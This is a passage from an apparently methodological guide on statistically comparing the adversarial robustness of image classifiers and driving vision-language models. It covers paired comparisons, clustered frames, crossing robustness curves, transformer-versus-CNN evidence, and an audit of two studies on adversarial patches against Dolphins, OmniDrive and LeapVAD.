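InternVL3 has 305 survivors but found only about 276 pedestrians without a patch, so the grey square must have helped it in at least 29 images. Liang and colleagues say that no failure in their results comes from poor baseline performance, because the grey control removes those cases. That claim is too strong if some survivors are images in which the model fails without a patch. Requiring the model to find the pedestrian both without a patch and with the grey square would exclude those images.

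Failure rates have the same denominator if every model is scored only on the images that all of them get right before the attack. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, did this for 18 image classifiers. They first attacked each classifier on whichever of 1,000 photographs it had classified correctly, then repeated the experiment on the 327 photographs that all 18 had classified correctly. The results were consistent with the main ones, although the models in that study all shared one task and one output format.

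The weakest model limits the size of the common subset. On Waymo, all eleven models could share at most 305 images. If InternVL3's and MiniCPM-V's survivors were unrelated, those two would share only about 112. The subset would also consist mostly of easy images, so its results wouldn't represent ordinary traffic. It is usually better to first drop models below a minimum accuracy, or to compare two models at a time on the survivors they share. The evaluator should then report the common-subset cASR and each model's accuracy over all images, with and without the attack.

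Some pairs of models are well matched even before this correction. Without a patch, the detector GDINO-Base found 90.7% of the Waymo pedestrians and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL found 90.3%. Their cASRs were 40.2% and 39.7%, respectively. Almost all of both models' failures were boxes in the wrong place. Nearly half of GDINO-Base's wrong boxes were on the patch, but few of Qwen3-VL's were.

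## Decide whether a difference is real and whether architecture caused it

On the Waymo images, the conditional attack success rates (cASRs) of GDINO-Base and Qwen3-VL differed by half a percentage point, which is too small to treat as a real difference. A gap of 8 or 16 points is harder to judge. It may come from the particular scenes tested, and other scenes could reverse the order. Even a real gap may come from the models' training or size instead of their architecture.

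### Compare the models scene by scene

Two models often find the same scenes hard. An evaluator who compares them on each scene separately can therefore cancel out much of the luck in the choice of scenes. This is a paired comparison. Suppose models A and B face the same 200 attacked scenes, each from a different drive (the numbers are invented):

| | B fails | B does not fail |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 76 | 24 |
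| A does not fail | 8 | 92 |

A's attack success rate (ASR) is 50% and B's is 42%. An evaluator who knew only those two rates would put the difference at 8 points with a 95% margin of 9.7, which is compatible with no difference at all. But the models had the same result in 168 scenes, which don't help to decide which model is weaker. In the other 32, A failed 24 times and B only 8. If *b* is the number of scenes in which only A fails, *c* the number in which only B fails and *n* the total, the standard error of the difference is

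SE = √{ [ (*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)² ] / *n* }.

This gives a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% margin of 1.96 times that, or 5.4 points. The true difference is therefore probably between 3 and 13 points, and A is the weaker model.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing whenever two language models answer the same questions. Pairing helps as long as the models roughly agree on which questions are hard. Models with very different architectures may agree less, so pairing may help less when comparing them.

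*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how large a difference must be to be statistically significant on a set of 164 programming problems when two models each solve about half. The threshold is 11 percentage points without pairing and 8 with it. If the evaluator also averages many answers to each problem, the threshold falls to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging would help in the same way with vision-language models (VLMs) whose wording is partly random.

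Turning off random word choice does not replace averaging over many answers. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Scoring one random answer per question gives a variance of 1/4. Always taking the likelier answer also gives 1/4, because every score is then either 0 or 1. Averaging many random answers per question reduces the variance to 1/12.

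### Frames from one run are not separate cases

The scenes in the first example came from 200 drives. An evaluator using a simulator often has only a handful of runs, with many frames from each. Successive frames show almost the same street from almost the same distance, so if an attack works on one frame, it will probably work on the next.

Education researchers have the same problem with pupils from one class. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

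DE = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of cases in each group. The within-group correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if frames from one run are no more alike than frames from different runs, and 1 if all the frames in a run have the same result. Dividing the number of frames by DE gives the number of independent frames that would carry the same information.

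For 5 runs of 10 frames with a within-run correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the design effect (DE) is 5.5, so the 50 frames give about as much information as 9 independent ones. If the attack success rate (ASR) is 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 28 points. An evaluator who treated the 50 frames as independent would report a margin of 12 points.

Taking more frames from the same runs adds little information. With 100 frames per run instead of 10, the 500 frames would be equivalent to only about 10 independent ones. Five more runs of 10 frames would double the information, to about 18 independent frames.

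Miller measured the effect on real language-model tests. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that treated the questions as independent. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

Pairing works for runs too. Here are the failures of two invented models in the same five runs of 10 frames:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | ASR |
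|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 76% |
| Model B | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 60% |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 16 points |

The evaluator can treat the difference between the models in each run as a single observation. The runs vary a lot in difficulty, but the differences are all 10 or 20 points, so the margin of error on the 16-point average difference is about 7 points. Without pairing the results by run, it would be about 51 points.

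### Why five runs are too few

Even the 28-point margin is only approximate, because the multiplier of 1.96 assumes many runs. For five runs, the usual multiplier is 2.78, which widens the margin to 40 points. An interval of 75 ± 40 extends past 100%, so the formula clearly doesn't fit the data.

The correlation ρ is also uncertain, because the evaluator has to estimate it from the same five runs. Model A's results give a ρ of 0.50. If the last run had produced 8 failures instead of 2, the estimate would have been 0.06.

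Model B had fewer failures in all five runs, but that isn't enough to show a difference at the conventional 5% level without further assumptions, such as the bell-shaped distribution used for the 7-point margin. If the models were equally robust and each run were equally likely to favour either of them, one model would come out ahead in all five runs 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of the time. Six runs can reach the 5% level, but only if all six favour the same model, which would happen 3.1% of the time.

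There is no safe minimum number of groups. In *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, MacKinnon (2025) says that most of the theory guarantees reliable results only for a very large number of groups, and that nobody can know when the number is large enough. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the standard formulas on simulated data. With small samples, the formulas gave intervals that were too narrow, even in the versions for grouped and paired data.

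If an attack never succeeds, the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the model could not fail. For an attack that fails in all of 20 independent scenes, the Wilson interval, one of the replacements that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, puts the success rate between 0 and 16%. For grouped data, they recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the overall rate while allowing the rate to vary between groups. It was the only method they tested that gave correct intervals at every sample size, but the simulated data followed the same assumptions as the Bayesian model.

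### Robustness curves can cross

A reliable difference at one perturbation budget may disappear or reverse at another. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, propose comparing whole robustness curves. For a classifier *f*, the curve is

*R*(ε) = P[ some *x′* exists with *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y* ],

where *y* is the true label of image *x*, *d* measures the distance between two images and ε is the budget. In words, *R*(ε) is one minus the robust accuracy at that budget. The curve starts at the ordinary error rate, where ε is 0, and can only stay level or rise. Researchers have to estimate it with real attacks, so the measured curve may be too low.

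In a simple example, one classifier has an error of 50% at perturbation budgets of both ε and 2ε, while another has an error of 0% at ε and 100% at 2ε. Testing only one budget could make either classifier look far better, depending on which budget was chosen.

The same thing happens with real networks. Risse and colleagues compared several published training methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of images misclassified under attack for four designed to make networks robust: adversarial training (AT), a robust loss (KW), and two methods that keep images away from the boundary between categories (MMR + AT and MMR-UNIV).

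| Budget | AT | KW | MMR + AT | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

AT has the lowest error at the smallest budget and the highest at the largest. KW and MMR + AT both beat MMR-UNIV at all three budgets, but the order within each of the other four pairs changes with the budget. In two of those four, the order changes only because of a one-point gap, which may not matter.

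All of these networks have the same small architecture, so their curves cross because they were trained differently. Curves for different architectures can cross too. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) found that the classifier DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt at a budget of 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255.

Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for only one budget. Testing two or three budgets reduces the risk of missing a point where the models' curves cross but doesn't remove it. Averaging over each whole curve would hide such a crossing. For a patch attack, the evaluator can plot ASR against patch size over the range of sizes an attacker could realistically use, since a crossing outside that range has no practical importance.

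### Report how stable the ranking is

Like the budget, prompts, confidence thresholds and converters can change a ranking, as the detectors and VLMs in the previous section showed. Before the attacks begin, the evaluator should choose one main setting and a list of reasonable alternatives, then report the difference in ASR for every pair of models under each setting. This invented report covers four pairs. A positive difference means that the first model in the pair had the higher ASR.

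| Pair | Difference in the main setting, with 95% margin | Range over all settings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +16 ± 7 points | +9 to +21 | A is weaker |
| A and E | +15 ± 8 points | −12 to +18 | Depends on the setting |
| B and C | −1 ± 3 points | −2 to +2 | Tie |
| A and D | +6 ± 15 points | +1 to +9 | Not enough data |

For A and E, the evaluator should say which settings reversed the order, because a buyer who will use only one prompt or threshold needs the result for that one. Agreement between settings doesn't make up for a lack of scenes. If A is weaker than D in all 12 settings but the evaluator used the same five runs each time, the evidence still comes from five runs.

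Declaring a tie requires evidence that the models are about equally robust. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough, because the test may simply have been too small, as with A and D. The evaluator should first decide what difference would be too small to matter, such as 5 points, and declare a tie only if the whole interval lies within that limit in every setting. The interval for B and C runs from −4 to +2, so they meet this requirement in the main setting, but the evaluator would still need to check the others.

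*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its limits in advance in this way. As a check, it also compares two samples of answers from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance. If an evaluation of driving VLMs finds a significant difference between two such samples, its margins are too narrow.

Testing more pairs of models also produces more false positives. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so even if all the models were equally robust, testing each pair at the 5% level would find about three significant differences on average.

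### Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

A real and stable difference between two models doesn't show that architecture caused it. The models usually also differ in training data, size, training method and image resolution, any of which can affect robustness. For example, Tang and colleagues found that networks built from a common design became less robust to attacks when their input images were larger.

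The longest dispute about architecture concerns two kinds of image classifier, convolutional networks and transformers. A convolutional network scans the image with small filters, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A transformer divides the image into squares and uses self-attention to combine information from all of them at every layer. In 2021, several researchers reported that transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks.

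*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) argued that the comparisons were unfair. A typical comparison was between ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, and ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million. The models also differed in training data, training length and data augmentation (the random alteration of training images).

For a fairer test, Bai and colleagues chose ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size, DeiT-S, with 22 million parameters. They trained both on the same photographs for the same number of passes, and the networks reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. They then trained new versions of both adversarially, and attacked them with AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. At first the transformer was well ahead. But the two networks also used different activation functions, the simple formula that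 each artificial neuron applies to its input. ResNet-50 used ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, and DeiT-S used a smooth alternative called GELU. Changing this one component closed the gap:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

GELU is a component of the network, though Bai and colleagues describe it as part of the transformer's training recipe. The first two rows therefore show that architecture can matter a great deal, but the experiment undermines the idea that self-attention made the transformer more robust.

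The comparison between the last two rows doesn't isolate architecture as well, because the training still differed. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser (the method that adjusts a network's parameters) and became unstable with the transformer's augmentation. DeiT-S did much worse with ResNet-50's training recipe. The equal scores are therefore results for two combinations of architecture and training.

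Differences in training explained the whole gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S under a patch attack. When the attack placed four textured patches on each image, ResNet-50's accuracy was 19.7% and DeiT-S's was 47.7%. But only DeiT-S had trained with strong augmentation, including CutMix, which pastes part of one training image over another. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the same three augmentation methods, its accuracy under attack rose to 48.6%. The best combination they tried raised it to 52.4%, but 48.6% is the fairer figure to compare with DeiT-S because the augmentation was the same.

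### A larger comparison with a different answer

RobustART, Tang and colleagues' benchmark, compared 49 architectures, all trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same simple augmentation and learning-rate decay schedule. Only the optimiser differed. Most convolutional networks used SGD, while the transformers used AdamW because transformers can fail to train with SGD. Transformers were more robust to adversarial attacks than convolutional networks of similar size.

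This seems to contradict Bai and colleagues because the two studies tested different conditions. RobustART's ranking comes from networks without adversarial training and relies mainly on small budgets. Under similar conditions, at a budget of about a quarter of one brightness step, Bai and colleagues also found the transformer ahead, with 22.1% robust accuracy against 17.8%. At 4/255, both networks fell to 0%. The transformer's advantage disappeared only after adversarial training and the change of activation function.

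The same recipe can also suit one architecture better than another. Switching ViT-B/16, one of RobustART's transformers, from the shared recipe to one designed for transformers raised its clean accuracy from 66.7% to 75.1% but lowered its robust accuracy at the smallest budget from 22.3% to 18.7%. Changing the optimiser to AdamW raised the robust accuracy of MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, from 11.4% to 21.6% under one attack, but usually made ResNets less robust.

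RobustART also shows how much models in the same family can differ. Two convolutional networks with almost the same size and clean accuracy, WRN-101-2 and RepVGG-B3, scored 36.6% and 23.7% under the same attack. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small areas of the image, behaved more like the convolutional networks. "Transformer" may therefore be too broad a category for a claim about robustness.

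Researchers still disagree about whether transformers are more robust. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) accepts that many early claims for transformers rested on unfair comparisons, while *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that transformers generally do better. Unequal training is also still common. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares two convolutional networks and two transformers under the same threat model, but one of them, ResNet-101, had a shorter training schedule, a different optimiser and weaker augmentation. The paper discloses these differences, which mean that ResNet-101's robustness can't be attributed to its architecture.

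### The effect of architecture can depend on training

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, ICCV 2025) suggests that there may be no single answer. It compares seven methods of self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels, with one ordinary supervised network. All eight used ResNet-50 in the main comparison. The researchers then kept each trained network fixed and added parts for segmentation or detection. The table shows how much of the original score four of the networks lost under attack.

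| Training method | Classification | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 46% | 74% | 79% |
| VICReg | 48% | 74% | 84% |
| SwAV | 57% | 75% | 76% |
| Supervised | 55% | 78% | 79% |

The attacks and scores differ between tasks, so only figures in the same column are comparable. In classification, SwAV lost the most of all eight networks and VICReg was among those that lost the least, but in detection VICReg lost more than SwAV. The core network had the same architecture every time, so any part of the 11-point range in classification that isn't due to chance must come from training.

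Two of the training methods were also available with transformers, and the effect of architecture reversed between them. With DINO, the average loss in classification was 55% for ResNet-50 and 42% for a transformer. With MoCoV3, it was 46% for ResNet-50 and 61% for a transformer of similar size. A study that used only one of these methods would have found either transformers or convolutional networks more robust, depending on the method.

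The DINO transformer had about four times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so size could explain its advantage. Size can't explain the MoCoV3 result, though, because a transformer four times the size of ResNet-50 still lost 51%. Çağatan and colleagues used networks that other groups had trained, so they couldn't control every detail of the training.

### What would support a causal claim

The most convincing evidence comes from changing one component and keeping the rest the same, as Bai and colleagues did when they replaced ReLU with GELU. The evaluator should train each version several times with different random starting weights, since even two training runs of the same design can differ. The attacks on both versions must also be comparably strong, as the reversal among the spiking networks showed.

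Keeping the training the same is harder when the best recipe depends on the architecture. One solution is to train every architecture with every recipe. If the same architecture is more robust under all the recipes, its advantage doesn't depend on which of them is used. If the ranking changes, as it did between DINO and MoCoV3, the evaluator should report the effect separately for each recipe. If a recipe fails completely on one architecture, the evaluator can instead put equal effort into finding a good recipe for each architecture.

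A claim about a whole family of architectures also needs several models from that family. Bai and colleagues had 50,000 test images, but their main comparison included only one convolutional network and one transformer. More images would make the measurements of those two networks more precise, but wouldn't show whether other networks in their families behave the same way.

An evaluator may need more models than expected to show that one family is more robust than another. Suppose an evaluator tests three models from each of two families, and all three from one family are more robust than all three from the other. If family made no difference, so that every ordering of the six models was equally likely, a complete separation like this would still occur in 2 of 20 cases, or 10%. With four models per family, it would occur in 2 of 70, or about 3%. Different sizes of one design count for less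 than separate designs because, like frames from one run, they are not independent.

Liang and colleagues' two box-token VLMs had higher cASRs than the three free-text ones. With only five models, a clean split in either direction would occur by chance 20% of the time, which weakens the evidence that output format explains the difference. The types of failure also support this explanation, but the direct test would be to train one VLM in both output formats and attack each version with a patch designed for it.

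### When the cause doesn't matter

A carmaker choosing between two finished vision systems can reasonably ignore whether architecture caused the difference in their robustness. It will buy the architecture, training data and image resolution together, so it only needs to know which system fails less often under realistic attacks. A regulator that sets a maximum failure rate also only needs results for the finished systems. Matching the systems' size or training could mislead both of them, because the matched versions would not be the ones on the road.

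They still need paired scenes, enough separate runs and a ranking that holds across realistic settings. They also need to limit their conclusion to the versions they tested. If the supplier retrains the model on new data, the result may no longer apply, even if the architecture stays the same.

The cause matters when someone applies the result to a different system. An engineer who chooses a transformer for the next model because the last one was robust assumes that the architecture was responsible. A regulator that requires or bans a type of architecture, instead of setting a limit on failures, makes the same assumption.

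## Worked audit: three driving models compared through a common text space

In two studies from Clemson University, Fernandez and colleagues compared the same three driving VLMs: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In the first, published in March 2026, they measured how often an adversarial patch makes each model recommend a dangerous action. In the second, from April (its copyright line says 2025), they made a separate patch for each model and also tried it on the other two. In both papers, they rank the models and use the models' architectures to explain the ranking.

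Giving the models the same task improved on earlier work. In *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked Dolphins and two other driving models but scored each on its own benchmark, so nobody could tell whether a 9.6% drop for Dolphins was better or worse than a 17.0% drop for DriveLM. Even so, a close check does not support most of the rankings in the Clemson studies, though it does support their finding that all three models are easy to attack.

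### The models and their usual work

Besides the shared camera-only input and driving task, Fernandez and colleagues required public code and three different ways of connecting vision to language. The models also differ in much else:

| | Dolphins | OmniDrive (Omni-L version) | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link from image to language | Cross-attention | A small projection network (MLP) | A VLM lists critical objects, then a language model decides |
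| Image encoder | CLIP | EVA-02-L | Part of Qwen-VL |
| Driving data in training | Real video | Real street scenes | Real scenes and the CARLA simulator |
| Usual input | Video | Several cameras | Several cameras or several frames |
| Output | Free narrative | Text with 3D coordinates | Objects, reasoning and an action |

The shared task was closed-loop driving, in which a model's decisions move the car and so change what it sees next. Only LeapVAD was clearly built and tested for this. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested OmniDrive on open-loop planning, which compares a planned path with a recorded drive. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) present Dolphins as a conversational assistant and warn that it needs help with planning because its training lacked the relevant instructions. Even so, Dolphins recommended an inappropriate action in only 3.8% of unattacked frames, the lowest rate of the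 three.

It is also unclear whether the test was closed-loop. Both papers use the term, but they describe recording an approach to the patch and then collecting the models' answers to frames taken every half second. A paired comparison is possible if all the models saw the same recordings, but if each model drove the car, one that braked would have seen different frames from one that accelerated.

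All three models received images from a single forward-facing camera, but OmniDrive was trained on other views as well, and neither paper explains what replaced them. Image size may matter too. Dolphins shrinks each image to 336 by 336 pixels, so a patch that fills 5 to 7% of the width is only 17 to 24 pixels wide. The papers don't give the corresponding size for OmniDrive or LeapVAD.

LeapVAD may have had an advantage on the test roads. In *Continuously Learning, Adapting, and Improving*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 frames from seven CARLA maps to train its predecessor, LeapAD. One of those maps was Town04, where both Clemson studies took place. In *LeapVAD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2025) also used CARLA data for the newer model. If those frames came from the same maps, LeapVAD was trained on the test roads, while the other two models were trained on real roads.

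LeapVAD can also change during a test. After an accident, it adds a corrected example to a memory bank that guides later decisions. The Clemson papers don't say whether this feature was on. If it was, the model in the fifth run may have differed slightly from the model in the first.

### The two scenes

In the first scene, the crosswalk, the car travels at 30 km/h and the patch is on a bus shelter. In the second, the car travels at 85 km/h in the right-hand lane of a highway, beside a concrete barrier. The patch is on a billboard and measures two metres by one. The attack succeeds if the model recommends turning right, towards the barrier.

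Using both scenes helps detect a model that always returns the same answer. Accelerating is dangerous at the crosswalk but acceptable on the highway, so a model that always recommended it would fail one baseline and pass the other. But every crosswalk scene includes a pedestrian, so the crosswalk test can't show whether a model brakes needlessly.

A more serious gap is that the baseline runs had no patch, not even a control such as a grey panel or an ordinary advertisement, so nobody can calculate a conditional attack success rate (cASR) from them.

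The two papers also differ on which answers at the crosswalk are dangerous. The March paper gives "accelerate" as the target. The April paper lists both "accelerate" and "maintain speed" as unsafe, although its formula still counts a single target action. The difference could affect LeapVAD in particular if it kept LeapAD's "IDLE" command, which means the car should hold its speed.

### Where each converter was used

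The studies used several converters, but neither describes the one that matters most:

| What the studies measured | Converter |
|---|---|
| How close the output was to the attacker's sentence while the patch was being made | CLIP text embeddings |
| Whether a description mentioned the pedestrian or barrier (March) | Keywords |
| How much the patch changed a description (March) | Sentence-BERT similarity, and BLEU-4, which measures overlap in short word sequences |
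| Whether the model recommended the dangerous action (both studies) | Not stated |

The last row is the attack success rate (ASR). Both papers give a formula that counts the frames in which the action equals the target, but neither gives a rule for reading an action from a model's text output. In the March paper, Fernandez and colleagues present the CLIP space as the basis of a fair comparison, yet the only calculation they specify in it is the one that guided the attack. The diagram in the April paper suggests that CLIP was used to identify the action, but the body of the paper mentions "parsing text outputs". The ASR could therefore come from a similarity threshold, a parser or a person, and each would make different mistakes.

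Actions are also much easier to read from some of these models' outputs than from others. LeapAD gives one of four speed commands, and LeapVAD adds steering commands, so a simple parser should make few errors on either. OmniDrive can return a planned path as a series of coordinates, where acceleration appears as widening gaps between points, and Dolphins writes a sentence. Neither paper reports the converter's error rates for any of these models.

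The March measure of text similarity has a related problem, because its scores may partly reflect how each model words its descriptions. At the crosswalk, the similarity between attacked and unattacked descriptions was 0.58 for LeapVAD and 0.49 for Dolphins. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that LeapVAD's two-part decision process gives it some robustness. But LeapAD describes each object in a fixed form, with its distance, direction and box. If LeapVAD does the same, its descriptions of two different scenes would share much of their wording, while two free narratives might share little. Comparing two descriptions of the same unattacked scene would show how much similarity to expect from each model.

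The keyword results are more informative when combined with the recommended actions. Under attack at the crosswalk, LeapVAD recommended accelerating in 68.4% of frames, and its description contained a pedestrian word in 48.2%. If both figures cover the same frames, both must have occurred in at least 16.6% of them. On the highway, there must have been at least 27% of frames for each model in which its description contained a barrier word and it recommended a right turn.

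Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a model can detect a hazard and still recommend a dangerous action. That may be right, but the keyword search can count false detections. The highway barrier keywords include "concrete", for example, so "a concrete road ahead" would count as detecting a barrier. Reading the descriptions of the frames where a counted detection came with a dangerous recommendation could settle the question.

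### March: the ranking depends on the measure

The March study supports several rankings of the same three models:

| Measure | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both scenes | 76.0 ± 2.4% | 73.5 ± 2.6% | 75.0 ± 3.1% | Unclear |
| ASR, crosswalk | 73.1% | 71.8% | 68.4% | Dolphins |
| ASR, highway | 79.2% | 75.6% | 81.7% | LeapVAD |
| ASR at 10 to 25 metres, crosswalk | Intermediate | 82 to 91% | Lowest | OmniDrive |
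| Longest run of failed frames, on average | 7.4 on the highway | 6.2 to 6.9 | 7.1 to 7.8 | LeapVAD |
| Attacked crosswalk frames with no pedestrian word | 78.8% | 65.2% | 51.8% | Dolphins |

The combined rates are within 2.5 points of each other, and their margins overlap. The paper doesn't define the margins or give the number of runs. Its significance tests account for the similarity of frames from the same run. They compare each model under attack with its own baseline, so they can show that the attack had an effect but not that one model is weaker than another.

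The other rankings are also questionable because they may rest on very few frames. At 30 km/h, a car covers about 4.2 metres between frames, so the band from 10 to 25 metres contains three or four frames per run. At 85 km/h, it contains one or two. Some of the reported rates at particular distances also look like fractions of very small numbers, such as 88.9% (8 of 9) and 62.5% (5 of 8). This is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to print the number of frames beside each point.

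The longest streak of failures depends partly on the number of frames in each run, which varied from 8 to 12. A model that fails on every frame would score 8 in the shortest runs and 12 in the longest. Dividing by the number of frames would remove this difference.

The March text also contradicts its own table on missed objects. Fernandez and colleagues describe LeapVAD as the most robust at detection in both scenes. On the highway, however, LeapVAD's rate of mentioning the barrier fell by 35.3 points, compared with 32.9 for OmniDrive. OmniDrive also mentioned the barrier more often under attack, at 58.3% against 52.1%.

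### Did every model face its own patch?

The March method section says the search for a patch worked by "querying Dolphin VLM". Elsewhere, the paper refers to querying "the VLMs", so the phrase may be a slip or an example. But if the search queried only Dolphins, the figures for OmniDrive and LeapVAD measure transfer attacks, which gave those two models an advantage.

The April study measured both kinds of attack in the same scenes, so its results might be expected to show which kind the March study used:

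| ASR | March | April, patch made for Dolphins | April, patch made for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDrive, crosswalk | 71.8% | 58.3% | 84.4% |
| LeapVAD, crosswalk | 68.4% | 62.1% | 71.7% |
| OmniDrive, highway | 75.6% | 61.7% | 85.7% |
| LeapVAD, highway | 81.7% | 65.4% | 73.9% |

The March and April rates don't match. OmniDrive's March rates are almost halfway between its two April rates, and LeapVAD's March highway rate is higher than both of its April rates. LeapVAD was the weakest model on the highway in March but the strongest against its own patch in April. Both studies used the same map and about the same number of queries per patch, so the change needs another explanation. These rates may simply vary this much when the work is repeated.

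### April: one patch for each model

When each model was attacked with its own patch, OmniDrive had the highest ASR at the crosswalk (84.4%), followed by Dolphins (76.0%) and LeapVAD (71.7%). The order was the same on the highway, and also for a universal patch that Fernandez and colleagues optimised on all three models together (69.8%, 64.3% and 63.5%). This agreement is the best evidence in either study that OmniDrive is the least robust of the three.

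The comparison is still not strong evidence because each rate comes from only five runs. That can leave a margin of error of 28 points or more, and the largest gap here is 12.7 points. Pairing the runs might narrow the margin, but the paper doesn't report results for individual runs.

There was only one patch per model and scene, so more runs alone would not solve the problem. A search that starts from random noise can find a good patch one time and a mediocre one the next, so OmniDrive may be less robust, or the search may have found a better patch against it by chance. Several independent patches for each model would help to distinguish these explanations.

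The April paper also reports two different success rates for the same attacks. At the crosswalk, the ASRs for Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD are 76.0%, 84.4% and 71.7%, but the "frame-level" success rates are 82.3%, 89.1% and 78.5%. The paper defines ASR as a share of frames but treats the first set as results for whole scenarios. With five runs, a rate for whole scenarios could only be a multiple of 20%, and none of these figures is. The models rank in the same order in both sets, but both sets are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how they differ.

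### The transfer table, recalculated

Fernandez and colleagues next tested each patch on the models it was not made for. They define the transfer rate as

transfer rate = ASR on the new model / ASR of the same patch on its own model.

A rate of 1 means that the patch works equally well on both. Here is their crosswalk table, with the printed transfer rates in brackets:

| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
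|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% (0.77) | 62.1% (0.82) |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% (0.73) | 84.4% | 68.5% (0.81) |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% (0.91) | 72.1% (0.85) | 71.7% |

Five of the six transfer rates follow the formula, all except the one for LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive. The formula gives 72.1 / 71.7 = 1.01, but the table has 0.85, which is 72.1 divided by OmniDrive's own 84.4. The highway table has the same error in the same cell, which has 0.87 although 74.3 / 73.9 = 1.01.

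The error changes the study's conclusion about which model is most vulnerable. A model's vulnerability score is the average transfer rate of the two patches made for the other models. The first row below comes from the paper, and the rest are new calculations from its published success rates.

| Crosswalk score | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD | Most vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.820 | 0.810 | 0.814 | Dolphins |
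| Using the stated formula throughout | 0.820 | 0.886 | 0.814 | OmniDrive |
| Dividing by the tested model's own ASR throughout | 0.835 | 0.773 | 0.911 | LeapVAD |
| Average ASR, with no division | 63.5% | 65.2% | 65.3% | LeapVAD, by 0.1 points |

The same calculations for the highway rank the same model first in every row. The stated formula, for example, gives scores of 0.835 for Dolphins, 0.897 for OmniDrive and 0.831 for LeapVAD. Their average ASRs are 66.2%, 68.0% and 68.1%, respectively.

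Dolphins failed least often under transferred attacks, although the paper calls it the most vulnerable to them. The difference is under two points in both scenes, so the fairest conclusion is that none of the three models is clearly the most vulnerable.

The ratio is a poor way to rank the tested models even without the error. OmniDrive's patch succeeded on 68.5% of LeapVAD's frames, for a transfer rate of 0.81. LeapVAD's patch succeeded on only 65.2% of Dolphins' frames, but its transfer rate was 0.91 because it had done less well on LeapVAD itself. A patch that does poorly on the model it was made for therefore makes every other model look more vulnerable. Dividing by the tested model's own ASR instead measures how much an attacker loses by not having a patch made for that model. That can be useful, but finding out which model would fail most often requires the raw success rates.

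The conclusion that LeapVAD's patches worked best on other models still holds, by both the ratio and the raw ASR. Correcting the error raises their average transfer rate at the crosswalk from 0.88 to 0.96. But there was only one LeapVAD patch per scene, so the result may be due to two good patches rather than to LeapVAD itself.

### Do the architectures explain the results?

Fernandez and colleagues argue that the image encoder is the main reason patches transfer. They group Dolphins and LeapVAD as CLIP-based models and report that patches transfer especially well between them, while OmniDrive's different encoder partly protects it. That pattern comes from the wrongly calculated cell. These are the averages for each pair of models in both directions, again recalculated from the published rates:

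| Pair | Crosswalk ASR | Highway ASR | Crosswalk transfer rate by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins and LeapVAD | 63.7% | 66.8% | 0.86 |
| OmniDrive and LeapVAD | 70.3% | 72.6% | 0.91 |
| Dolphins and OmniDrive | 60.0% | 63.0% | 0.75 |

Patches transferred best between OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which belong to different groups under the explanation. The groups are also not very distinct. According to Wang and colleagues, who built OmniDrive, its EVA-02-L encoder was trained to reproduce CLIP's features. For LeapVAD, the April table lists Qwen-VL-7B as a whole without specifying an encoder.

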